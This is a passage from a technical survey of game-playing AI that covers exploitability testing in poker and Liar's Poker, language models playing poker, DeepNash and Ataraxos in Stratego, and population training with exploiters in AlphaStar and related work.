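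Lisý and Bowling developed a test for such programs, called *local best response*, that needs little computation. The tester can look up how the program would play any hand, but can't see which hand it holds. After each of the program's actions, the tester uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most, assuming that either the program folds immediately or both players only check or call for the rest of the hand. A true best response would win at least as much as this crude strategy, so the tester's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

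The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier programs from Alberta. The table shows the tester's winnings in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Program | Tester only folds or calls | Tester also chooses from 56 bets in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
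| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 468 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 376 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 330 |

All four programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of them, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

Most of the programs' losses came from grouping the cards, since the tester won heavily even with bet sizes the programs were built to handle. But a program that distinguished every hand and handled only a few bet sizes lost 240 big blinds per 100 hands when the tester used other sizes. When the tester had to use the program's own bet sizes, the tester lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands, although an exact best response would have won 9. A program can therefore beat this tester and still be exploitable.

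Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with both weaknesses. It planned the early part of each hand with a simplified game, then calculated a more detailed strategy during play that accounted for the opponent's actual bets. In January 2017, it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the computation took more than 15 million processor-core hours. The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses, so the match was a much harder test than one between programs that don't adapt. The result still doesn't establish an upper limit on what a perfect opponent could win.

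### Poker with more than two players

Carnegie Mellon and Facebook extended these methods to six-player poker in 2019 with Pluribus. One copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This was good evidence that Pluribus played well, but not that its strategy was an equilibrium.

The proof that CFR converges to an equilibrium fails with more than two players. Against one opponent whose strategy keeps changing, a player's average result equals the result against that opponent's average strategy. This no longer holds with two opponents, because their strategies may change together from round to round, and averaging each one separately discards that correlation. Even a true equilibrium would not protect Pluribus if several opponents changed their play at once. Pluribus's developers therefore judged it by its results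 against people.

Hold'em may also make this problem look easier than it is. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, point out that most players fold early, leaving two players to finish most hands. They chose Liar's Poker instead, where everyone stays in. Each player holds a few hidden digits. Players take turns either raising a bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. Their program, Solly, learned by self-play with a method first used for Stratego.

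Solly played small versions of the game against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. Against two opponents, it won 17 units per 100 hands, but the standard error was 15, so this could have been luck. Dewey and colleagues then froze Solly and trained new agents solely to beat it. In the three-player game, one of these agents won about 25 units per 100 rounds from two copies of Solly. In the two-player version, the trained agent won 12 units per 100 hands, while the human experts had won 4, with a standard error of 10. Like local best response, these agents give only a minimum for Solly's exploitability, since a better agent might win more.

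Two opponents can also help each other by accident. Solly beat OpenAI's o3, a language model, by 9 units per 100 hands one-on-one. Against two copies of o3, Solly lost 3 units per 100 hands, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. The copies never agreed to cooperate, but each made bids that closely reflected its hand and treated the other's bids as doing the same, so their bids shared information about their hands.

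### Exploiting a weak opponent

Cepheus and Libratus play the same way whether the opponent is an expert or a beginner, so they win less from weak players than they could. Suppose Ann notices that Ben never bluffs with the jack. She can take advantage by always betting the king, never betting the jack, and folding the queen whenever Ben bets. The table gives her results in chips per 100 hands.

| Ann's strategy | Ben never bluffs | Ben plays his best response to Ann |
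|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Exploits Ben's habit | +5.6 | −33.3 |

If Ben notices what she is doing, he can bet every time she passes and fold the jack and queen every time she bets. Ann is risking the loss of an extra 28 chips per 100 hands to gain 11. Ben may even have deliberately avoided bluffing, to lure her into playing this way.

One compromise is the *restricted Nash response*, which *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) describes as playing to win "carefully". The program solves the same kind of modified game as Li and Huang's agent, in which the opponent follows a model of its past behaviour part of the time. The more often the opponent follows the model, the further the solution moves from equilibrium towards a full best response.

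Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a stricter rule, under which a program risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes that lose even against an equilibrium strategy. The program's expected result then never falls below the value of the game. But some weaknesses can't be exploited without taking a risk. The rule would not let Ann exploit Ben, because he loses nothing by never bluffing while she plays her equilibrium strategy.

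AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues published in May 2026, learns when to deviate. Its neural network takes as input all the hands it has played against the current opponent. It trained against strong versions of itself, older versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

In Leduc hold'em, the program won 110 big blinds per 100 hands from these flawed players, and 54 when the researchers hid the record of past hands. Against flawed players it had never met in training, it won 116 with the record and 52 without, so it had learned to recognise general styles of play and hadn't just memorised its training opponents.

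Murgoci and colleagues also report that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, and conclude that it gave up little strength. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. The flawed players didn't respond to AlphaExploitem either, although one switched styles every 50 hands. A better test would use an opponent trained to bait it, as Ben might bait Ann.

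### Taking away a player's options

All these measures of exploitability assume that the rules stay the same. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an adversary that can remove one of a player's legal actions before the player chooses. The security equivalent is an attacker who disables one of the defender's tools. In Kuhn poker, the adversary learned to make its victim call with the jack and fold the king. The victim lost about 1.01 chips per hand, compared with 0.02 without interference. When the adversary could only replace the victim's chosen action with another, the victim lost 0.24.

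The choice of where to interfere mattered more in larger games. In Leduc hold'em, an adversary that removed actions in about 65 situations lowered the victim's result to −2.32 chips per hand. Removing actions in the same number of randomly chosen situations lowered it to −1.03. In a version with 40 cards, the victim's result was −3.00 against a trained adversary and −0.63 with random removal, but Kujur did not match the number of situations in that comparison.

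More training with the missing actions did not restore the victim's results. Practising with randomly missing actions improved them from −2.45 to −1.82 in one test, but another form of random practice did not help. An equilibrium strategy for the original game doesn't protect the victim either, because removing actions creates a different game. Kujur notes that CFR would have to solve that new game from the beginning. The adversary in these tests could usually see the victim's private card, which made it very powerful, but it still did serious damage in Leduc when it could see only public information.

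### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models can explain poker theory well, and several public contests have tested whether they can apply it. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) had six models play each other in two-player matches of 1,000 hands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals win far less than that against competent players, so the figure mostly reflects how badly the other models played. No model dominated in another contest, Vals AI's *Poker Agent*. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added a poker tournament to their Game Arena in February 2026. Such contests can rank the models but, as with the programs of 2016, they don't show how well any of them plays in absolute terms.

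*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead tested every model against the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium and had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, and the results were adjusted for luck.

| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16 |
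| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 |
| Grok 4 | −60 |
| Folds whenever possible | −65 |
| GPT-4 | −136 |

These were among the leading models in March 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. OpenAI's models had improved from −136 to −16 in less than three years. GPT-5.3 still made some basic errors. It misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also found that models took actions that didn't follow from their own reasoning.

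The models did considerably better when they had help applying their knowledge. Li, Wang and Huang wrote a program that describes the current situation to the model, selects relevant advice written by expert players and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0. Both models lost much less than Slumbot had, without calculating an equilibrium during play.

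But these scores leave out an important kind of mistake. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so, like any equilibrium player, it doesn't punish them for taking good actions too often or too rarely. Ben's refusal to bluff would not lower his score on such a benchmark. The language models have similar habits. When an opponent raises at the start of a hand, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best cards and calls with almost everything else, so the opponent can tell what it has when it re-raises. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable for this reason, but they did not measure how exploitable they are. Softmax, which runs a public ladder for AI poker players, measures exploitability exactly, but only in Kuhn and Leduc poker.

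## Stratego and games with large amounts of hidden information

The strongest poker programs keep track of every hand the opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a computer can work out how to play all of them. In the board game Stratego, each player hides 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would need about 30 quadrillion years to go through them all.

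Stratego is a war game on a 10-by-10 board. The players secretly arrange their pieces on their own four rows, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their piece's rank. The lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board, and both leave if the ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. A player who advances an unrevealed piece on a strong enemy piece may have a stronger one, or may be bluffing.

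### Why poker methods don't scale

In poker, a player's best move with one hand depends on how they would have played other hands, because the opponent has to guess which one they hold. Poker programs such as Libratus therefore work out strategies for all possible hands together. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that this approach needs more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which makes it impractical for Stratego. A game of Stratego also often lasts hundreds of moves and is hard to divide into small separate problems the way poker programs divide poker.

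Counterfactual regret minimisation, the main poker algorithm, has further drawbacks. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) reports that one common version would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰ situations in each round of training on Stratego, whereas a single game visits at most about 4,000. The algorithm's final strategy is also an average over all training rounds, so a program using neural networks would have to store many old networks or train another one to imitate their average.

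Stratego therefore needed a method that learns from complete games and whose latest strategy, not just its average, approaches equilibrium.

### Cycles in matching pennies

The game *matching pennies* shows why this is difficult. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Ben if the choices match, and Ben wins 1 from Ann if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time.

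Suppose both players learn by a *policy-gradient* method, which makes an action more likely when it earns more than the alternatives. Ann starts by choosing heads 60% of the time, and Ben starts at 50%. Ben does better with tails, so he shifts towards tails. Ann follows him, which gives him a reason to shift back towards heads. Their strategies keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it.

A penalty for straying from a fixed reference strategy can stop this. *Magnetic mirror descent*, a method that Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, uses such a penalty. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write its update as

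$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,D(\pi,\pi_t) - \alpha\,D(\pi,\rho)\Big]$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the current payoff of action *a*, *ρ* is the reference strategy and *π*ₜ is the player's current strategy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two strategies are and is zero when they are identical. The parameter *α* sets the strength of the pull towards the reference, and *η* sets the step size, because a small *η* heavily penalises moving far from the current strategy in one round.

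With two actions and a 50/50 reference, the solution is simple. Let *p* be the probability of heads, *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) its log-odds, and *d* how much more heads earns than tails. Then

$$L_{t+1} = \frac{L_t + \eta d}{1 + \alpha\eta}$$

With *η* = 0.5 and no penalty, Ann's probability of heads falls from 60% to 30% by round 7, then rises to 85% by round 15, and the swings keep growing. With *α* = 0.5, it falls to 45%, rises to 52% and settles at 50%.

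The penalty works only if the steps are small enough. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the players' distance from it, measured in log-odds, by √(1 + *η*²)/(1 + *αη*).

| Penalty *α* | Step *η* | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −11% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +6% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5% |

When the penalty is small, the swings shrink only if *η* is less than about 2*α*, so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

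A strong penalty allows faster learning, but it distorts the result when the equilibrium differs from the reference. In the guard game, the attacker hits the more valuable target 20% of the time at equilibrium. If both sides have a 50/50 reference, the attacker settles on 49% when *α* = 1 and 23% when *α* = 0.1. A program can get both speed and accuracy by starting with a strong penalty and large steps, then reducing them together.

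### DeepNash

DeepNash, a program from DeepMind, took a different approach. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call its method *regularised Nash dynamics*. It keeps the strength of the penalty fixed and moves the reference:

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player. Charge each player for straying from it, and pay the charge to the opponent so that the game stays zero-sum.
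2. Let both players learn in this modified game until their strategies stop changing.
3. Use the resulting strategies as the new references, and repeat.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on matching pennies, with *α* = 0.2 and reference strategies that choose heads 99.9% of the time. Ann settles at 90% heads and Ben at 26%. When these become the new reference strategies, Ann settles at 47% and Ben at 39%. After another repetition, they settle at 48% and 50%. The sequence provably converges to an equilibrium if each step is exact, but DeepNash had to approximate the steps with a neural network.

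DeepNash did not use search during play. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a games website, and reached third place in both the annual and all-time rankings. It won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. DeepMind described the game as "mastered" in its announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022).

Sokota and colleagues, who built a later program, dispute this. Perolat and colleagues described Gravon as the largest online platform for Stratego, with some of the strongest players, but Sokota and colleagues say that most players had left by then and that the final 2022 ranking lists only 25. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. In demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship,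 DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. These results support the critics' view that DeepNash had reached expert level but was not yet better than the best human players.

### How Ataraxos learns

Sokota and colleagues first released their program, Ataraxos, in November 2025 and published a revised account in 2026. One neural network places the pieces one at a time before the game, and another chooses the moves. Both learn entirely from self-play. The setup network provides the starting positions for the move network, and the results of the games train both.

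Ataraxos weakens its penalties and shrinks its updates during training. For moves, the reference strategy picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The setup network instead gets a bonus for varied arrangements. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalties too slowly left the program's playing ability underdeveloped. Weakening them too quickly brought rapid early gains, but the program's play then lost its randomness. The program could learn little after that and was often easy to exploit.

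The move network also trains only on moves that seem much better or worse than its usual play. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. It also produced a stronger program, for reasons Sokota and colleagues have not fully explained.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

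The estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one developer's recollection of how long training took. But Ataraxos needed far fewer games, so faster hardware and software can't explain the whole difference.

Some theory supports this kind of training. Liu and colleagues proved that a policy-gradient method with a suitable penalty can approach the equilibrium of the penalised game while learning from sampled games. The proof guarantees that at least one strategy produced during training is close to that equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. It also doesn't cover large neural networks like those in Ataraxos.

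### Guessing the hidden pieces

During a match, Ataraxos improves on the move network's choices by searching ahead. It can't consider every possible arrangement of the opponent's hidden pieces, so it samples likely ones from a *belief network*. This network uses everything the player has seen to predict the hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account so that the full arrangement is plausible. It learned from records of self-play games, which include the true identity of every piece.

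The search has three steps:

1. Sample possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. For each candidate move, play the game forward from these positions for 40 turns, with the move network choosing for both sides. Average the network's estimates of the final positions.
3. Use these averages as the values *q*(*a*) in one more magnetic mirror descent update, for the current decision only. Then draw a move at random from the updated strategy.

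Suppose there are two legal moves, made by different pieces. The move network chooses the second 30% of the time, and the search rates it 0.02 higher than the first. With the match settings, *η* = 50 and *α* = 0.002, the update raises the second move's probability to 53%. The program still randomises, so the opponent can't predict its move with certainty.

Sokota and colleagues tested versions of the search with parts removed. The table gives their Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from results.

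| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| No penalty for leaving the move network's strategy | 1,733 |

Full search should score about 67% against the move network alone, by the usual Elo formula. Without the penalty in the bottom row, search plays much worse than no search, because it exploits quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

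Even the full search assumes that the opponent sets up and moves like Ataraxos, but people may not. Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with random parts switched off to help it handle unfamiliar play. Extra computing time also can't improve a decision beyond what a single update allows. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from Zhang and Sandholm (2026), whose program Obscuro was the first to reach superhuman strength at Fog of War chess, a chess variant in which players can't see the whole board.

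### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games online against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Sokota and colleagues designed the match to give him a chance to find weaknesses in the program. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and they told him that the program would not adapt to his play. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

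Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 85%, an unprecedented margin at the highest level of human play. If the games had been independent and the players equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not really independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach between them, but that should have helped him.

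The program then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 World Championship. Those players varied widely in strength, so the match against Niemeijer is better evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman. The demonstration games show that it could handle a range of styles.

Players noticed that Ataraxos's setups were less predictable than human ones and that its moves revealed less about its pieces. It often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It used some common bluffs sparingly but tried others that people consider too risky. It learned these habits through self-play.

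### Barrage Stratego

Barrage is a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side and more risk and bluffing than the full game. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos for it and arranged four series of 50 games against top players, again telling the players that the program would not adapt.

| Opponent (world ranking) | Version | Wins–losses–draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No search | 29–17–4 | 62% |
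| Sébastien Crot (3) | No search | 36–12–2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No search | 26–21–3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31–14–5 | 67% |

The version without search played first because the belief network was still training. Its narrow win over Niemeijer could easily have been luck. The version with search then beat him more clearly, even though it used the same setup network, whose arrangements he had already faced in 50 games.

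The same general design also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two.

### What a human opponent can miss

Both sides in Stratego have the same pieces, so an equilibrium strategy would score at least 50% on average against any opponent, apart from any advantage in moving first. Niemeijer scored 15% against Ataraxos, so he found no way to exploit it that outweighed its advantage in ordinary play, even though he knew that any weakness would still be there in the next game. This result is much better evidence of robustness than DeepNash's games on Gravon.

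But 20 games is a very small search. A program training against a frozen copy of Ataraxos could play millions of games and try strategies that no expert would consider. Researchers have tested Go programs and Solly, the Liar's Poker program, this way. None of Ataraxos's match opponents had trained this way.

Even a trained opponent would give only a lower bound on Ataraxos's exploitability. Perolat and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to find a true best response in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues have published their Stratego code, so other researchers can at least look for a stronger opponent.

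### Exact exploitability in five smaller games

Exploitability can be computed exactly in smaller games. Rudolph and colleagues, who include several of Ataraxos's developers, wrote software that does this for five games with 6 million to 27 million information states. One is a form of liar's dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. In some versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses a turn, while in others the player tries again. Each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

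The researchers used this software to compare seven learning methods over a total of 7,000 training runs. In each game, they tried 50 settings of each method, with three runs per setting, then ran each of the best five settings ten more times.

| Method | Basis | Exploitability results |
|---|---|---|
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in every game |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly uncompetitive, but sometimes solved one version of Hex |
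| NFSP | Best responses to the opponent's average play | Occasionally matched the policy-gradient methods |
| R-NaD | Regularised Nash dynamics, as in DeepNash | Occasionally matched the policy-gradient methods |
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | General policy-gradient methods | Strongest overall, and roughly equal |

Simple methods such as PPO can work well in games with hidden information, but only with enough regularisation. Researchers had generally assumed that these methods fail because they cycle between strategies instead of converging. PPO already includes a bonus for randomness and a limit on the size of each update, which have much the same effect as the two penalties in magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier tests made PPO look weak partly because they set the bonus too low.

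They also had the trained programs play each other, and the methods ranked in much the same order as they did by exploitability. This gives some support for comparing programs through matches when exploitability is impossible to compute.

The comparison has other limits. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one variant of each older approach, although dozens exist. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving. The researchers also chose the range of settings while expecting policy gradients to win. They published their code and all their results so that supporters of the other methods can look for better settings.

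## StarCraft II and training against a population of opponents

Ataraxos trained by ordinary self-play and used penalties to keep its strategy from cycling. The alternative is to train against a population of opponents, so that an agent must remember how to beat earlier ones. The difficulty is deciding which opponents to include and how often to play each one.

### The double-oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum published a precise version of this idea in 2003, called the *double-oracle method*. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response, and each side has one. The method works as follows:

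1. Give each side a small set of strategies.
2. Find the equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each side can use only the strategies in its set.
3. For each side, find the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, choosing from every strategy in the full game.
4. Add these responses to the sets and repeat. Stop when neither side can improve on its result in the restricted game.

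Suppose the guard game has three targets, worth 4, 2 and 1 to the attacker, and both sides start with only the first target.

| Round | Guard's set | Attacker's set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Attacker earns | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | Both choose the first | 0 | Attack the second |
| 2 | First | First, second | Guard the first, attack the second | 2 | Guard the second |
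| 3 | First, second | First, second | Guard the first 2/3 of the time, attack it 1/3 of the time | 1.33 | None |

In round 3, an attack on either of the first two targets earns 1.33 on average. The third target is worth only 1, so the method has solved the full game without adding that target to either set.

The method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game if the best responses are exact, but nobody can compute an exact best response in a game like StarCraft. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning to train approximate best responses and estimates the payoffs in the restricted game by having its agents play each other. If every trained response is nearly the best possible, the final mixture is nearly an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning rarely guarantees responses that good, so the result may be an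 equilibrium only among the strategies PSRO has found.

Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) used this approach in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, which simulates the outdoor game on a map. The attackers choose among three fixed rules, such as taking the shortest path to a flag or steering around defenders. The defenders follow a single rule, such as chasing the nearest attacker, but a central planner can hide parts of the map from each defender, which changes where that defender goes. The planner uses reinforcement learning to find which parts to hide.

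On a 12-square grid, the attacker at first captured the flag every time. The planner then found a way to stop an attacker who steered around the defender, but one who took the shortest path still got through. Its next plan blocked the shortest path but not the detour, so both sides chose randomly among their plans, and the attacker succeeded half the time. Later plans blocked both routes. On a street map with 200 junctions, the method cut the average number of captures from 1.40 to 0.65 over ten random starting positions.

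In one game on the street map, each new attacking rule became the most common in the attackers' mixture as soon as it entered the population. Frost and colleagues suspect that the defenders' plans were highly specialised to the attackers already in the population. They did not test the plans against rules outside the attackers' library. Training against a population can therefore protect an agent only to the extent that the population resembles the opponents the agent will later face.

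### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. Each player can see only the areas near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Units counter each other much like the moves in rock-paper-scissors, so agents trained by simple self-play tend to cycle through strategies.

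DeepMind's program AlphaStar dealt with this by training in a *league* of opponents, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Every agent first used 971,000 recorded games to learn to imitate human players. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then improved the agents, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

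The human games were essential because many good strategies are hard to discover by chance. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and random experiments almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. In one comparison, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, while one that made full use of the data reached 1,540.

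The league had 12 learning agents of three types. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

| Type | Number | Opponents | After adding a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Keeps learning |
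| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with some of their older versions if it is losing badly | Restarts from the imitation stage |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Restarts a quarter of the time |

Main agents met difficult opponents more often. The chance that agent *A* played a past opponent *B* was proportional to

$$\big(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^{p}$$

where a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose *A* beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With *p* = 2, it plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games. If it played them equally often, it would waste many games on opponents it already beats. It might also neglect a rare strategy that always defeats it, because losing to one player among hundreds barely lowers an average.

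A weak agent learns little from losing every game, so exploiters that were losing badly used a different weighting, *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the chance of winning. This favours opponents of similar strength. With the same three opponents, the shares would be 21%, 58% and 21%.

A main exploiter only has to find a way to beat the current main agents, even if any other opponent could easily stop it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. Restarting exploiters encourages each one to look for a new weakness. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai that can play at starcraft*, Vinyals said exploiters helped teach AlphaStar to build complete defensive walls, because they would sneak through any gap. Researchers later repeated this cycle of attack and retraining with the Go program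 KataGo.

The league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents. These tests used one map, one of the game's three playable races, and no exploiters. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

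| Training opponents | Rating | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced almost the highest rating, but its agents forgot how to beat some of their predecessors. Training only against past versions prevented this but slowed progress. Combining the two methods avoided both problems. Adding main exploiters then raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit. On a measure that compares the best mixtures of agents from different leagues, the league scored 6% without exploiters, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both types.

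### AlphaStar's ranking and the argument about speed

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each. Many observers objected that it had won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019) examined the objection in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and found it mostly correct. Unlike human players, the program also didn't have to move a camera around the map. In January 2019, Komincz beat a version with a more human-like view by exploiting what Korzekwa calls a blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

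DeepMind responded by restricting the version it tested online later that year. This version had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and typically waited another 370 milliseconds between observations. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, while people averaged between 234 and 317.

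Rock Paper Shotgun points out that people waste many actions by repeating the same command, so these counts may understate AlphaStar's advantage. AlphaStar could also still select units anywhere on the map. But Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and is one of the paper's authors, said its control was excellent without being superhuman. When the researchers trained agents with a higher speed limit, the agents got worse, perhaps because they practised controlling units instead of learning varied strategies. The objection is therefore much weaker for the online games than for the 2018 matches.

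AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. Its best rating was 6,275, close to Wünsch's 6,336. But its opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't play it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how exploitable it was.

### Weaknesses that people found

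Komincz told DeepMind that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the final version's weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues identify one in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing, so it responded too late to uncommon strategies. In the recorded online games, Grandmaster players easily beat it with strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game.

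DeepMind had included a cannon rush among 17 test strategies, each played by a specially trained agent. The main agents improved against these agents as training went on, so doing well against a program's version of a strategy did not guarantee doing well against a person's.

Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that weaknesses in a strong agent are too hard to find by searching the whole range of strategies. Their program, ROA-Star, gives each exploiter a specific plan. Some exploiters refine plans that already work well for the main agent, and others try plans it has barely explored. ROA-Star also learns to predict what its opponent is building and earns a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

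The researchers tested both main agents against every agent from the two leagues. ROA-Star won 44% of games against its hardest opponent, while the rebuilt AlphaStar won 1%. But they trained the rebuilt version for only 10 days on fewer computers, so the original AlphaStar may have been more robust.

Three professionals then played 20 games each against ROA-Star and tried to find its weaknesses. ROA-Star won 32 games and lost 28. It was ahead of all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues consider it robust because none of the players found a strategy that beat it every time. But 20 games each may not have been enough to show where the decline would stop.

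### Tests with newly trained exploiters

Researchers can also look for a program's weaknesses by training new programs against it, as they did with the Liar's Poker program Solly. Wenzhe Li, Zihan Ding and colleagues used this test in *FightLadder* (2024), a study of the fighting game Street Fighter II. They trained agents by several methods, froze the highest-rated agent from each so that it stopped learning, and trained a new agent, called an exploiter, to beat it. Ding included the study in a doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table gives separate figures for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

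| Training method | Best rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League, as in AlphaStar | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| All past versions equally | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, learning at different speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
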